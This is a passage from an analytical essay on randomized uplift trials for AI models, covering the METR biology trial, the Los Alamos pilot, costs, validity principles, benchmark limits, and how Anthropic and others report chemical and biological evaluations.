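A model can change while a study is running. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees noticed that a model that had been able to run code and install software began refusing more requests, although its name stayed the same. If an update reaches all participants at the same stage of the study, the result reflects a mixture of two systems, but if some participants finish before the update and others start after it, they have received different treatments.

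Companies could prevent a model from changing during a study by keeping a dated version available until the study ends. For their 15-minute Turing test, Jones and Bergen requested "gpt-5-chat-latest". That name doesn't identify a fixed version, so another team that requests it later may get a different model.

Researchers can't rerun a finished study on a new model as they could a benchmark, because they have to recruit new participants, who will have more experience with AI than the first group had. The two METR trials began about six months apart, and in that time the tools, the developers' habits and their willingness to take part all changed.

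The biology trial's finding of no significant uplift from mid-2025 models provides little reassurance about models released since. By contrast, a demonstration that AI can do something usually remains valid as models improve. The Turing test is a partial exception because its results also depend on what people expect of machines, and Jones and Bergen point out that they might change quickly as those expectations change. Interrogators with another two years' experience of chatbots might find it easier to recognize GPT-4.5 as a machine when it plays a slang-using introvert.

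## When is such an experiment worth its cost?

The 2025 biology trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to Luca Righetti's essay for METR. The team had to design and pilot the laboratory tasks, get ethics approval and recruit participants before the lab work began. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. Companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, which is far too short for such a trial.

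The dispute about cost is mostly about uplift trials, because judging experiments are much cheaper. A Turing test, for example, can take five minutes per conversation. The biology trial cost about $12,400 per participant, and it needed about 880 people to detect a doubling of the odds of success. A trial of that size would have cost less than the nearly $11 million this average implies, because most of the costs don't depend on the number of participants.

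Benchmarks can also be expensive to build. Righetti puts the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions, at about $0.4 million and LAB-Bench, a broader biology benchmark, at $2.9 million. Researchers can spread this cost by rerunning a benchmark on every new model. But Righetti argues that much of a benchmark's value for safety came from showing that models did worse than experts, and that new models now overtake experts on most biology benchmarks within months.

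### Trials to medical standards

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* makes the case for holding AI trials to the standards of medicine and other fields with a long history of experiments. Companies and governments use the results to decide about releases, safeguards and regulation, and those decisions depend on what access to AI causes. The 33 guidelines rest on five principles, which readers can treat as questions about any study:

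- **Construct validity:** Does the outcome measure the ability that the researchers say it does?
- **Internal validity:** Did access to AI cause the difference between the arms?
- **External validity:** To which people, tasks and systems does the result extend?
- **Statistical conclusion validity:** How large is the effect, and how certain is it?
- **Transparency, repeatability and verification:** Can outsiders check the work and repeat it?

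Some of the guidelines are demanding. Researchers should use the 0.005 significance threshold for new causal claims, which requires larger samples. They should also give the control group the same interface with the AI features disabled, and record harms, such as loss of skill, in both arms. Other guidelines take little effort, such as declaring any support from an AI company, including free access to its models.

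The strength of a causal claim should also depend on how far others can verify it. There are four levels of verification. At the first, researchers only disclose what they did. At the second, they also share their data and materials. At the third, an independent party confirms that these are complete and that the code works. At the fourth, others repeat the analysis or the whole study.

*Principles and Guidelines* rejects a lighter version of its guidelines for small teams, because strength on one principle can't make up for weakness on another. That is a poor reason to discourage partial adoption, although it is true of a study's main conclusion, since perfect random assignment doesn't make a meaningless outcome informative. The biology trial fell well short on statistical power, but its registration, blinded assessment and control group still made the result worth having. *Principles and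 Guidelines* also acknowledges that nobody has tested whether following the guidelines improves research.

### Description instead of hypothesis tests

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) came to nearly the opposite view after a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. They asked ten employees without laboratory experience to insert a gene into bacteria so that the bacteria would produce a precursor of insulin. Five employees, chosen at random, could use only the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. The task took three days, and anyone who failed could try again.

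On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT and one of the five without it finished all three days. The 95% confidence interval for this 40-percentage-point difference runs from about −16 to 73 points. After second attempts, the totals were four and three, but a laboratory test found the intended product in only three samples from the ChatGPT group and two from the other. With five people per arm, a difference would have had to be four successes to reach statistical significance.

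Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that statistical power and formal hypothesis tests don't make sense for uplift studies, because people vary too much in aptitude and motivation and success is too hard to measure. They recommend that researchers instead record in detail where people go wrong and how they use the AI, and give these observations as much weight as the numbers. While preparing the study, for example, they noticed that a version of ChatGPT with voice and video often told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. A success rate would not have revealed this problem. One possible safeguard it suggests is for models to refuse to give detailed instructions for operating laboratory equipment.

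They also recommend choosing a task that almost nobody can finish without AI, which leaves room to measure any benefit. If the task is also too hard for people with AI, there may be a floor effect. To address this, they suggest splitting the task into independent segments, so that someone who fails one can still attempt the next.

### Regular trials that check cheaper tests

Righetti wants large trials about twice a year, on a schedule separate from companies' model releases. Companies would keep running benchmarks on each new model, and the trials would show how well those benchmarks predict what people can do. Companies could pool money for the trials, or government institutes could run them. Righetti thinks the main obstacle is finding people who can organize the trials, not the cost.

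Romero-Severson and colleagues are closer to this plan than their rejection of hypothesis tests suggests. Like Righetti, they don't think anyone can run an uplift study for every release. They propose using large studies, perhaps run by a consortium, to find out exactly where AI helps, and then designing benchmarks that test new models in those situations. Righetti would instead use trials to check benchmarks.

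### Nine difficulties

Paskov and colleagues contacted 53 researchers and interviewed 16, only one of whom was from an AI company. The studies the interviewees discussed had a median of 110 participants and were typically smaller than the biology trial. From the interviews, the team identified nine challenges and rated how much each one stems from language models rather than from trials in general.

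| Challenge | Example | Specific to language models? |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the AI the same throughout | The provider updates the model without notice | Yes |
| Choosing the control condition | People's ordinary tools already include AI | Partly |
| Differences in skill with AI | Some participants have never used a chatbot | Partly |
| Contamination and spillover | Control participants open a chatbot on their phones | Partly |
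| Effects of expectation | Participants know whether they have AI | Partly |
| Measuring the right outcome | One route to a harmful goal stands in for many | Slightly |
| Recruiting the right people | Attackers won't take part, and lawyers cost too much | Slightly |
| Documenting the study | Companies withhold methods for security reasons | Slightly |
| Interpreting results across models and time | Nobody can simply rerun the trial on a new model | Slightly |

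A rating of "partly" means that researchers in other fields know the problem but their usual remedies fall short, and "slightly" means that those remedies still mostly work. The ratings are the team's own judgments, and the last one seems too low. The usual remedy for an outdated result is to run another trial, which works for a drug that stays the same for decades but not for a model that its maker replaces within months.

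Two of the proposed solutions could reduce costs. Companies often release a product in stages, and researchers can compare users who get it early with those who get it late, as long as early access doesn't depend on skill or interest. This method suits questions about productivity better than questions about weapons. AI agents could also stand in for participants in a pilot, so that researchers find badly designed tasks before paying human participants. But the agents' results are a poor guide to how people will perform. In the medical trial, simulated patients outperformed real ones.

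### What a decision-maker loses without a comparison

In the biology trial, 14 of the 77 novices with AI produced the harmless virus, and so did 9 of the 76 people without it. Most of those 14 would therefore probably have succeeded without AI. A team that had observed only people using AI might have reported the 14 successes as an alarming sign of what chatbots make possible.

Asking participants how much the AI helped is no substitute, as METR's first trial with programmers showed.

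The Los Alamos researchers had a control group, so their method avoids this mistake. Their case against hypothesis tests is weaker, because researchers can still estimate the effect when people vary, by recruiting more of them and assigning them at random. They also say that regulators and developers don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer, but company safety policies contain thresholds. One of Anthropic's, for example, is whether a model can significantly help people with basic technical training to produce chemical or biological weapons. A detailed description of how people use the model isn't enough to decide this without an estimate of how much it helps.

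Romero-Severson and colleagues offer a rule of thumb for the size of the AI group. If a determined attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, they suggest about 100 people to observe successes that occur about 1% of the time. A group of 100 has only a 63% chance of including at least one such success. Raising that chance to 95% would take 299 people. Even then, researchers would need a control group to judge whether the AI was responsible.

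Observation is still better for explaining a result, as the reanalysis of the biology trial's chat transcripts showed. A trial can collect experimental and observational evidence from the same people, and keeping the transcripts adds little to its cost.

### What a slow trial loses

Participants in the biology trial started work in June 2025, and the results came out in February 2026, when the models they had started with were at least eight months old. If a new trial began every six months and took equally long, the models in the latest published result would be at least 8 months old when it came out and at least 14 months old by the time the next result replaced it.

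Righetti accepts such a delay only for releases that a company can partly reverse. If a trial shows that a model on the company's own servers is more dangerous than expected, the company can tighten its safeguards, but it can't recall a model whose weights anyone can download. A delay is also unacceptable if a few months of misuse could do intolerable harm. Righetti therefore wants companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows that they need them.

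A continuous trial, which Righetti mentions as a possibility, could shorten the delay by adding new participants as new models appear. Researchers would also have to keep recruiting control participants, so that both arms are always drawn from the same period.

Righetti also points out that adding another model costs little once participants are in the laboratory. But if everyone in the AI arm can use every model, the trial estimates the effect of access to all of them. Measuring each model's effect separately requires more arms and more participants.

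Checking benchmarks against trials will also take time. If each trial gives one estimate of uplift to compare with a benchmark score, two trials a year will produce six pairs in three years. With six pairs, a correlation has to exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant. Until then, a trial can show that a benchmark was badly misleading, but not that one is reliable.

### When a benchmark is enough

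A benchmark can be enough to rule a capability out. STREAM, a reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, describes a hypothetical multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which science students score 60%. Answering such questions is probably much easier than guiding someone through real laboratory work, so a model that scores below 60% is very unlikely to give expert help, and an expensive trial would add little. A score above 60% is only weak evidence that the model can help, because a model might pass the test and still fail with real users.

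This reasoning works only if the low score reflects the best the model can do. A model may also score low because it refuses dangerous questions or has too little computing time. The question format can also hide an improvement. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* reports that OpenAI's o1 and o3 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test when they had to pick one correct answer. When they had to identify all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

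A trial is most useful once models pass the easy tests and nobody knows whether people would benefit from using them. It also has to be able to change a decision. A $1.9 million trial with a one-in-ten chance of leading a company to correct a mistake is worth its cost if the correction is worth more than $19 million. The stakes in biosecurity could easily be that high, which supports Righetti's view that money isn't the main obstacle. A trial so small that it would probably miss an important effect is harder to justify.

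### What companies and governments do now

The EU's AI Act requires evaluations of the most advanced models, and California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require companies to report safety evaluations publicly. None of these laws requires a randomized trial.

When the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers, only Anthropic had reported an uplift trial. In that trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring biological weapons. Anthropic included two more trials in its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of that report, participants in the virology trial made an average of 4.3 critical errors with the new model and 6.6 with the older Opus 4.6.

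Anthropic's September 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5.1 relies on less controlled evidence. Small panels of experts rated how much the model had helped them. Two of three chemists compared it to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it the lowest possible score. In another exercise, five biologists, each paired with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to plan a defense against an engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease, but graders couldn't reliably tell their teams' plans from the other three. Anthropic concludes that the model largely closed the gap in expertise. But every team had the model, so the exercise can't show that there would have been a gap without it.

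*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), an outside assessment of Anthropic's chemical and biological tests, agrees that the model probably can't replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. It objects that this judgment may rest on fewer than ten people and that no third party checked it. It calls for more experts, and for new automated tests in case human evaluations become too slow.

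STREAM would make such judgments easier to check, though companies don't have to follow it. It has 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, including how long the safety team had to consider the results before release, but it offers only preliminary advice on uplift studies. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* found that seven of the 23 applicable criteria were not met by any of the three company reports. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees also complained that company reports on uplift studies don't make clear whether participants had a day or a week to do the task.

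Anthropic says it may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its risk assessment. This is a reasonable rule, but outsiders can't tell whether the company is applying it correctly unless they know what result would change the assessment. STREAM asks companies to report that result and whether they registered it beforehand. This was one of the seven criteria that none of the three reports met.
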